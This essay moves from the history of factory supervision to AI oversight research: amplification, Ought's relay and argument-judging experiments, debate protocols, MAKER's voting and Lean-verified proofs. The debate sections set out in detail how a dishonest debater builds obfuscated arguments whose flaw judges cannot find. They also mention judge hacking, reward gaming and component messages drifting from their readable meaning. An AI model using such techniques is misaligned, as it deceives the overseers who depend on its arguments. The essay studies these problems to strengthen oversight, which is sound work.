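The cost of half-finished goods can be estimated. In *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) asked whether employers imposed strict hours to keep the stages of production in step or to make people work harder. In the UC Davis chapter, he compares two imaginary weaving mills. Arkwright Mills opens for 66 hours a week, and everyone must be there throughout. Freedom Mills opens for 79.2 hours and lets weavers choose when to work, as long as each completes 66 hours' worth of work by the end of the week. Freedom Mills needs more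 coal and supervision because it is open longer. It must also hold up to 13.2 hours' worth of stock between stages so that nobody has to wait for an absent colleague.

Clark puts the total extra cost at about 3 per cent of the wage bill. Yet in the early nineteenth century, factories using the same techniques as independent workers paid about 17 per cent more per piece. The savings from coordinating workers could not have covered that premium.

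Weekly wages in the factories were about 60 per cent higher. Since the weekly wage is the piece rate multiplied by the number of pieces, the ratio of work done was

1.60 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.37.

The factory hands were therefore doing about a third more work each week, which made expensive machines profitable. Suppose a worker's weekly output is worth 20 shillings after materials, and the machine costs 9 shillings a week whether it runs or stands idle, leaving 11 shillings for wages. If discipline raises output by a third, to 26s. 8d., the machine still costs 9 shillings, and 17s. 8d. is left for wages, which is 61 per cent more. With hand tools that cost almost nothing, a third more output leaves only a third more for wages. An employer in a hand trade could not have paid the 60 per cent more that people seem to have wanted for putting up with discipline.

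This also explains why potters were still setting their own hours in the twentieth century. An ordinary piece of earthenware could pass through 29 pairs of hands, so pottery owners had as much reason as the owners of weaving mills to coordinate their workers, but potteries had little machinery per worker. Pin factories were similar, with 14 steps and simple hand-powered machines.

The rules in the disciplined mills were often only loosely connected to output. One early cotton mill fined workers for dancing, for looking out of the window, and in one case for "terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". A typical fine for coming five minutes late was two hours' wages, far more than the lateness cost the firm. Yet discipline did not make people equally productive. Among 13 experienced weavers working the same hours on the same kind of cloth in a shed in 1923, the best got 93 per cent of the possible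 output from the looms and the worst got 70 per cent.

Clark argues that workers were in effect hiring the employer to make them work. Someone working at home loses almost nothing by starting five minutes late, or by delaying another five, but by Saturday these delays have reduced the week's earnings below what the worker would have liked. A locked factory gate and a heavy fine remove the temptation. The labour market offers some support for this reading. The parish of Manchester had 182 working cotton mills in 1838, so a worker who hated one mill had at least a hundred other employers within walking distance. With so many rivals bidding for the same workers, the factory owner in Marglin's account would have found it hard to keep the proceeds of the extra work.

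The evidence that people worked harder in factories is stronger than the evidence for the psychological explanation, which Clark himself calls speculation. A fully rational worker could have matched the factory's pace at home, or accepted a high weekly quota at Freedom Mills. Outworkers also tended gardens and smallholdings, so a low output of cloth did not always mean idleness. The comparison may also overstate the factory's effect, because the mills may have attracted steadier people who would have produced more anywhere.

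### Markets, roads and know-how

Langlois agrees with Landes that factories won because they were efficient, but traces the change to the growth of the market. Large and predictable sales made it worthwhile to buy special machinery and reduce each job to a routine. The machinery raised fixed costs, which made it more expensive to let a worker slow down. In his account, the need for supervision was thus a late consequence of market growth. Shanks (2024), a student paper whose history extends to America in the 1830s, also finds that market growth and production costs explain more of the change than transaction costs alone.

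Langlois adds that supervision may have been a form of teaching. Textile outworkers often worked as hard as factory hands, but they had never tended a powered machine alongside fifty other people, so an overlooker who corrected them all day could have been teaching them how to do it as much as making them work hard.

Rick Szostak argued in 1989 that better transport made it attractive to gather workers in one place even before the new machinery, which many of those workplaces later adopted. As roads and canals improved, manufacturers could bring in materials regularly and sell to distant customers who expected goods of a uniform standard. His account explains the workshops that came before engines, which Landes's does not. Its weakness is that cheap transport also helped the merchants who put work out. Langlois notes that in many trades putting-out was still growing after the Napoleonic Wars.

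Joel Mokyr argued in a 2001 article that the difficulty of sharing knowledge was the decisive reason production moved into factories. A household could learn all it needed to know about hand spinning, but it could not so easily learn about machinery, chemistry and repairs as well. When several specialists each know part of the process, it helps to have them work close together. Mokyr concluded that cheap communication should allow some work to return to the home. The jenny fits his argument poorly, since cottagers copied and improved it very quickly without learning how in a factory. A cotton mill of the 1830s, with its engine, shafts and hundreds of moving parts, fits it better.

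### Home and office in Chennai

Historians cannot randomly assign past workers to cottages or factories, but Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) ran a modern equivalent with data-entry workers in Chennai, India, for *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*. They set up their own business and recruited through newspaper advertisements. The planned sample was 300 to 350 operators, according to the research organisation IPA's project description, *Worker Selection, Productivity, and Firm Development in India*.

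Applicants took a test of speed and accuracy, then said whether they would rather work at home or in the office. The researchers randomly assigned them to one or the other for an eight-week job, with a better than even chance of getting their preference, so applicants had a reason to answer honestly. Everyone had identical equipment, and software recorded each person's output and idle time minute by minute.

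People assigned to work at home produced 18 per cent less than those in the office, which means the office workers produced about 22 per cent more. This is somewhat below Clark's figure of a third. Two-thirds of the gap was there on the first day. The rest appeared over the following weeks because the office workers learned faster, roughly as Mokyr and Langlois would predict, even though these workers had no need to collaborate.

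People who wanted to work at home were 12 per cent faster in the first test than those who preferred the office, so the office's advantage, at least in Chennai, did not come from attracting better workers. Those who wanted to work at home also lost more by doing so, 27 per cent against 13 per cent for those who preferred the office. Atkin and colleagues trace part of the difference to children and other duties, which gave people a reason to want to be at home but also interrupted their work there.

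The software recorded output equally well in both places, so better measurement of the product cannot explain the gap. The office may have helped by keeping regular hours, by putting managers and colleagues in sight, or by being free of children, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Other studies suggest that the effect of working from home depends a good deal on the home itself. Atkin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment at a Chinese travel agency, where staff who worked from home four days a week did substantially better. Those employees had volunteered, and they had a private room and at least six months' experience in the office. About a third of their gain came from having somewhere quieter to take calls. Emanuel and Harrington, in *Working Remotely*, studied American call centres before the pandemic and found that remote staff answered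 11 per cent fewer calls an hour than on-site staff, even though calls were routed at random from the same queue. Workers were not randomly assigned to remote or on-site jobs, so part of the difference may be due to who took the remote jobs.

A merchant in 1750 might still have chosen to have work done at home, even if home workers were less productive. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered women in West Bengal short data-entry jobs. Only 15 per cent took an office job, but 48 per cent took one they could do at home while minding children. Interruptions made the home workers less productive, as in Chennai, but an employer who insisted on the office would have lost most of the workforce. Putting-out was cheap in large part because it employed women in the same position.

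### Materials, quality, method and hours

Stolen materials were what employers complained about most, and factories seem to have done less about them than about other problems. Styles's chapter on embezzlement notes that miners took coal from the pits and that apprentices in small workshops were notorious for theft. Godfrey (1999), in *Law, factory discipline and 'theft'*, traces the taking of materials into the Yorkshire factories of the mid-nineteenth century. The inspectors whom the Worsted Acts had created to police cottage spinners were busiest between 1825 and 1850, when mills had largely replaced those spinners. Cox and Godfrey (2016), in *Policing the Industrial North of England 1777-1877*, describe the inspectors working in partnership with the Bradford police later in the century. We cannot say whether workers stole less per head than before. Ideas of what counted as theft were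 also changing, and Locker and Godfrey (2006), in *Ontological Boundaries and Temporal Watersheds in the Development of White-Collar Crime*, treat the period from 1750 to 1850 as a turning point. But if factories had cured embezzlement, the inspectors should have had less work.

Machines probably did more than supervisors to improve quality. Short reeling became a serious problem in the Lancashire cotton industry in the mid-eighteenth century, and Styles reports that it faded quickly after the 1760s as jennies and water frames replaced hand spinning. Many of those jennies were in cottages, where employers could not supervise the work. One likely reason for the decline is that yarn became plentiful, so manufacturers no longer had to accept short hanks.

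Owners also cared about method, both to teach it and to keep it secret, but they did not always need a factory to find out what a worker was doing. James Hargreaves, the inventor of the jenny, was an outworker for Robert Peel in 1764. According to Berg, Peel noticed that the household was returning more and better yarn, guessed that something had changed, and got Hargreaves to reveal the machine. Ordinary output inspection exposed the new process because the results were so much better, but it would not have exposed a change in method that left the yarn the same.

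The case for oversight is strongest for hours and pace. Henry Houldsworth ran a hand-spinning factory in Manchester in 1795, where he paid his mule spinners by the piece and let them work lightly on Monday and Tuesday and make up the time later. By 1816 he was enforcing a strict 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland, though even there the women who picked cotton without machines could come and go as they wished. He could have supervised his spinners' hours in 1795 but saw no point in it. He said that steady work had always been of some importance, but that it mattered less when a spinner tied up so little capital.

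Nobody has reliably measured how much oversight contributed to the move to factories, but the evidence suggests it was a secondary cause. Supervising workers' hours made powered mills considerably more profitable, and without it some might have lost out to cheap outwork. Supervision alone rarely justified the expense of building a factory. Marglin was right that owners valued control over the working day, but most began to pay for it only once they had expensive machines to keep running.

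## Factored cognition: experiments in which each worker sees one piece

Merchants put work out because home labour was cheap, and they accepted poor oversight as a consequence. By contrast, AI researchers who propose factored cognition want to divide work because they expect very small pieces to be easier to oversee than a whole task. Many of the early tests used people as the workers.

### A tree of people answering questions

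The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

If every Hugh asks ten questions, there are a million Hughs six levels down. Suppose the question at the top is whether a town should build a bridge. One Hugh might estimate the traffic, while another far below adds up a column of vehicle counts without knowing about the bridge. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement. He did not know whether a tree of imitated people would be as capable as the AI that imitated them.

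Nobody can run an endless tree, but a developer can train a model to approximate one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a method called iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question, splits it into subquestions and gives these to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
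3. The model trains to predict that final answer directly, without the person or the copies.
4. The improved model replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 repetitions of a fixed shuffle. A worker who cannot trace all 64 could ask where the item is after 32 shuffles, then where it ends up after 32 more. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models that trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split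 questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the program already contained a method for splitting every question, and as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments give no evidence about whether people can do the same with real problems.

### Why small pieces might be safer

The safety argument starts from the premise that small pieces of work are easier to check than large ones. A person who cannot judge a hundred-page design may still be able to judge whether one paragraph of it supports one claim. If every step is that small, a person can check any of them, and a model can learn to check them in the same way.

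A narrow worker is also less able to pursue a plan of its own. If it sees only a column of numbers, it does not know what the total will affect, and if it keeps no memory between questions, it cannot build on what it did before. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that ran many of the human experiments, made the related argument that models with little computation and memory would be less able to hide extensive knowledge from people. They claimed only that this lowers the risk.

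The workers' messages provide a record of the work. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an account of one of Ought's experiments, compares the system to a bureaucracy in which all officials simply do their jobs. In such a bureaucracy, an inspector could see everything that was going on by following the official flow of papers. The commenter adds that training does not produce such officials by default, and that in real bureaucracies people tell the boss what he wants to hear and gossip at the water cooler.

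Iterated amplification also weakens the argument about records, because the tree exists only during training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model may reach its answers in a totally different way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. An operator who runs that model may therefore get only an answer, without the readable record that running the tree would produce.

The argument assumes that checking every piece amounts to checking the whole, which can be false even when the checks are perfect. A manufacturer who had ordered the wrong count of yarn could measure every hank, find that they all matched his order and still have yarn he could not use. Somebody therefore also has to check the split, including whether the pieces together answer the question.

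### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought wanted to find out whether people could solve problems this way at all. In seven online sessions (Ought, 2018), groups of seven to ten people used a web application called Mosaic, which showed each person one piece of a problem at a time. They worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write.

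Ought also ran a simpler experiment between September and November 2018, in which programmers worked in relay. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. One problem is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

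The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes a problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the work was spread very unevenly, and some players could not have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made good progress, but a one-line bug in how the code recorded a number's first digit was still there when the last player finished. Every player after the mistake could read the faulty line, but ten minutes each was too short to understand the problem and the program well enough to see what was wrong with it. On another problem, players made 13 attempts and their final answer was off by one part in a hundred million,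 so the problem still counted as unsolved.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the full ten minutes to read it. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the wider problem, such as writing fast code to check whether a number is prime. Finding a bug often required knowing the wider problem, so players could divide up some of the writing of a program much more easily than the debugging. Ought noticed that it helped when players wrote tests for finished parts, because later players could run the tests without understanding the code.

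### Judging one step of an argument

Relay players had little time, but they could see everything. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) restricted what people saw and asked them to check work instead of producing it.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, with subclaims and short quotations to support them. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step, either some quotations and the subclaim they were meant to support, or the subclaims and the main claim. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

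People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, Ought's best setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is 69 per cent correct, while rejecting every claim would have been 51 per cent correct. Accuracy was 65 per cent with single-step arguments, so the experiment does not show that splitting arguments into more steps helped.

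The 69 per cent figure also makes the results look too good, because Ought chose the setting after seeing the data. Under that setting, a step failed if its most sceptical judge, or one close to it, gave the step less than a 23 per cent chance of being true. A more ordinary rule, which required about three-quarters of the judges to give a step at least even odds, let through nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even false steps.

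In eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not easily point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and the expert could not quote something the review didn't say.

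Other passages were misleading without the rest of the review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Details scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. No short quotation contained enough of these details, so a judge could assess the quotations sensibly and still reach the wrong answer.

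The rule that every step must pass becomes harder to satisfy as arguments grow. Suppose a judge passes a sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A sound argument of four steps passes with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. One of a hundred steps passes about once in 38,000 tries. Even if the judge passes 99 per cent of sound steps, a sound argument of a hundred steps passes only about 37 per cent of the time. Several judges can vote on each step to reduce these errors, provided they do not all make the same mistake.

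### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

A judge can avoid checking every step of an argument if somebody else looks for the bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in short statements while a person judges which has given the most true, useful information. In a recursive debate, an opponent challenges one step of an argument, then one step of the defence of that step, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. Nobody has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people could judge might be too long for an AI to produce.

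This works only if an honest opponent can find the bad step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Even the debater who wrote it might not know where the error was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

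Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides everything up to the square root into 1,024 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can know this, but neither knows which claim it is.

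A judge who picks 50 ranges at random has about a 5 per cent chance of including the false one. Even if the judge includes it, the range is far too wide to search, so the debaters would have to divide it repeatedly. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, since it looks quite unlike an honest proof. They worry more about a general method for making dishonest arguments look honest.

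Suppose a debater wants to defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then supports each assertion with two more, using new statements B and C that also have even chances of being true. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the truth of the four new assertions depends on A, B and C as follows.

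| What is actually true | The only false assertion |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If "if B, then A", then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| A is true, C is false | If "if C, then (if A, then F)", then "if A, then F" |

Each row is equally likely, so each assertion has a three in four chance of being true. Every further level doubles the number of assertions, but still only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

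An honest opponent who can't locate the flaw in an unsound argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If each argument has 1,024 steps and the unsound one contains a single error, a judge who checks 50 random steps of each will find no errors in the sound argument and will miss the error in the unsound one about 95 per cent of the time. The judge could tell them apart by checking every step, but the number of steps doubles with each level of the argument, from 1,024 at ten levels to more than a trillion at forty.

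As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they studied. Some of their honest arguments were also long and fragile. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in an individual step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or if it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. An employer who sampled yarn could also miss faults, but one short hank did him little harm, whereas one false step can make an argument's conclusion false. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer reliably, and people cannot always detect this without checking the whole tree of subquestions.

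### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by giving the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge the last one.

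Suppose a dishonest prover gives ten subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. To keep the example short, suppose a person can judge the next subclaim directly. If the prover bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

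0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that 90 per cent is too high also gains nothing on average. Hiding the error no longer helps the prover, because the prover can profit from the estimator's uncertainty only if it knows where the error is.

In a longer debate, the bets also test whether the estimator is consistent. If it gives a claim a 20 per cent chance, then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 70 per cent for the claim, a prover that bet the first figure was too low wins the difference on average. The stakes rise at each level, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator's probabilities conflict with each other or with a person's judgement.

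Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with *d* levels. An honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does, where ρ measures how fragile its argument is. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

*P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right 80 per cent of the time can therefore be held to roughly four-fifths of what an honest prover could earn. If training finds the best strategies for this game, the prover should answer nearly every question correctly.

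The first result requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it puts forward. It also requires the argument to be reasonably robust, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which works out to a one in four chance of error for each, so ρ is 4. A proof with twelve steps fails if any step is wrong, so a one in twelve chance of error per step is enough, and ρ is 12. With three levels, training on robust arguments like the first would need on the order of 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 debates before it gave a useful signal, compared with 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728 for fragile ones like the proof.

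An honest prover with only a fragile argument will lose, because the estimator can defeat it by doubting each step slightly. The protocol therefore rejects the long, fragile but correct arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano along with dishonest copies of them. This is sensible if accepting a false answer is dangerous, but it means the protocol cannot establish some true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep this kind of debate for messier evidence.

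The guarantee against dishonest provers is also hard to apply in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs one using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the estimator some other way. The limit on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. The estimator can consult the prover's own model, so the theorem does not cover a weak estimator facing a much stronger prover.

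The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The revision still leaves open what to do when the human judge is systematically wrong, or when a debater hides information in its choice of subclaims.

One later post that links to Barnes and Christiano is a research update from the same month about training models on debate games. According to its title, the training made proposals more accurate but also led to "judge hacking", which usually means exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

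### Paying for results and judging the method

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum according to what their builders supervise. With outcome supervision, a builder adjusts the whole system to improve its final results, however it gets them. With process supervision, people decide what each step should do and judge whether it does that well. Before the James Webb Space Telescope launched, engineers had a process-based reason to trust that it would work, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

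In the earlier sales example, outcome supervision would reward the system for correctly answering that the company had grown faster than its industry, even if the searcher had used a growth rate for the wrong years. Under process supervision, someone would judge the search separately and could mark it down despite the correct answer.

Payment by the piece was a form of outcome supervision, and a spinner could get short hanks past the merchant's simpler checks. A model can likewise learn behaviour that scores well on a measure without doing what its builder wanted. It does not need a spinner's motives, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that very capable systems might eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that were the easiest way to a high score.

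The merchant could measure the yarn, but for some of the work that Stuhlmüller and Byun most want AI to help with, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over several decades, the result arrives far too late to base anyone's reward on it. A supervisor can still check whether the forecaster searched for the right trials, excluded the badly designed ones and drew a reasonable conclusion from the rest.

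But judging work by its method can also hold back better methods. Hargreaves was free to build the jenny because Peel paid him for yarn, and an overseer who insisted on proper use of the spinning wheel might have stopped him. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system for results can almost always improve its score on any one measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole overtook the more structured systems that came first.

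A builder may start with separate parts that search, extract and summarise, then adjust them all to raise the overall score. The parts can gradually start passing along whatever helps the final result, and the messages in the readable record may no longer mean what a human reader thinks they mean.

Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system could resist this drift if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected any that blurred the others' roles. A commenter on their post doubts that the people maintaining a system would keep such a rule when dropping it would improve results. Yorkshire's manufacturers gave in to a similar temptation when they abandoned voluntary inspection. The commenter thinks separate parts are more likely to survive because they are cheap to reuse. For example, a robot-arm maker could buy a general vision model instead of training a new system. Another commenter replies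 that maintainers themselves have reason to care how a system gets its results, since one tuned only for results may fail when conditions change.

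## Million-step puzzles and formal proofs: work whose pieces can be checked

Ought's longest relay passed one programming puzzle through 41 people, and the final program had a one-line bug. AI systems have since completed much longer chains of divided work without an error. One made more than a million consecutive correct moves in a puzzle, and teams of agents have written formal proofs that run to millions of lines.

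### One move for each agent

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In tests from 2025, the best language models could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but failed almost every time with more.

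Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate agent. The agent's context contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
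- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The agent returns its move and the new position, which becomes the next agent's input. It isn't given the thousands of earlier moves, so they can't distract it. Each step is easy enough that a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, was the best value among the commercial models Meyerson and colleagues tried.

A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right still makes about one mistake every hundred moves. MAKER therefore runs several copies of the model on each move and chooses the move by vote.

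### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

The copies keep voting until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each copy is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Suppose also that all the wrong copies give the same answer, which is the worst case because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat.

Take *k* = 3 and a vote that the right answer wins by five to two. A particular sequence of votes with this result has probability *p*<sup>5</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. If every vote in it had gone the other way, the wrong answer would have won by five to two, and the probability of that is (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>*p*<sup>2</sup>. The first sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>3</sup>. Every other winning sequence has a mirror image too, and the factor is always the same, because the winner always finishes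 exactly three votes ahead. So for any *k*, the odds that the right answer wins are *p*<sup>*k*</sup> to (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and its chance of winning is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The chance of getting all *s* steps of a task right is this chance raised to the power *s*. With *p* = 0.99, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and the results for a million steps are as follows.

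| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1. Each vote added to the lead makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. In the real run, the model's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, and a lead of three was enough.

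The method depends on very small pieces. If each agent had to produce a run of 1,000 moves, two copies would hardly ever produce the same run, and the vote would take a very long time. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, pieces of that size would make the whole task roughly 20,000 times as expensive when *p* = 0.99.

MAKER also throws away suspicious replies before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a confused model often wrote at great length or formatted its answer incorrectly. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around one in ten. In early tests they repaired badly formatted replies, but it was safer to discard them and ask another copy, which took little computation because each reply covered only one move.

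### When most copies make the same mistake

The formula assumes that copies make mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. Over the full million steps, however, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would predict, especially when the system accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting. Stricter rules removed some of these correlated errors, mistakes that many workers make at once from a shared cause.

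The worst case was step 10,241, which took 18 votes before the right answer won. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. Some copies misread that peg and thought its top disk was 14, which was at the bottom, so they tried to put disk 13 there. The wrong votes were also divided, because the copies disagreed about how to write down the resulting position. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected the disk 13 move, since it puts a large disk on top of a small one. MAKER had no such check because the experiment was meant to test how reliable the models could be without one.

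If most copies make the same mistake, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose that on one unusual step 40 per cent of copies are right and the other 60 per cent agree on a wrong answer. The right answer then wins 23 per cent of the time with a lead of three, and less than 2 per cent of the time with a lead of ten. One such step in a million is enough to ruin the whole task, even if the copies are almost perfect on all the others.

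In the sales example, every copy of the searcher would lack whatever information the orchestrator left out. If it left out the years, ten searchers might well return the same growth rate for the wrong period, and their agreement would make the figure look more reliable than it was.

The researchers also supplied the plan. The procedure in every agent's context works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the tower would end up on the middle peg even if every agent followed the procedure perfectly and every vote was unanimous. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested only whether models can carry out a strategy, and they leave open how many important problems can be split into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents vote on how to split a problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, this version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error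 and got about 95 per cent of six-digit multiplications right. Like the disk puzzle, multiplication already has well-known ways of being split up.

### How a proof checker inspects pieces and joins

Mathematics has a stronger check than agreement among copies. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

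The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform that keeps each statement separate from its proof. The platform relies on Lean's design, which treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). To check a proof, Lean works out its type and compares it with the statement. The platform rejects any proof that contains new assumptions or the word "sorry", which Lean programmers use to mark an unfinished part.

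An agent that finds a statement too hard to prove can split it. To prove that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, for example, an agent might post two smaller statements, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*, then prove that the original statement follows from them. Lean checks this proof like any other, and the check fails if the agent forgets the odd case. If another agent proves the odd case only for numbers above 100, that proof has the wrong type and the platform rejects it.

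The film-review judges in Ought's experiment often accepted subclaims that didn't fully support the main claim. Lean rejects such gaps because each statement must include all its conditions. An agent can therefore work on its own piece without knowing what the piece is for. A bad split can waste time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, because Lean accepts the final theorem only when complete proofs support it. An agent cannot prove a false statement, but it can submit a disproof.

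A proof can fail as a whole even when every piece and every join passes its check. One agent might prove A by assuming B while another proves B by assuming A. Each proof would be valid, but neither statement would have any support. Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on directly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, on the night the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the team that this was not yet the final test. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and checked, among other things, that no chain of proofs was circular. A day later, they built everything as a single Lean project.

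Lean checked every step instead of a sample. A full build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, far less time than people would need to read 13 million lines.

### What people still have to check

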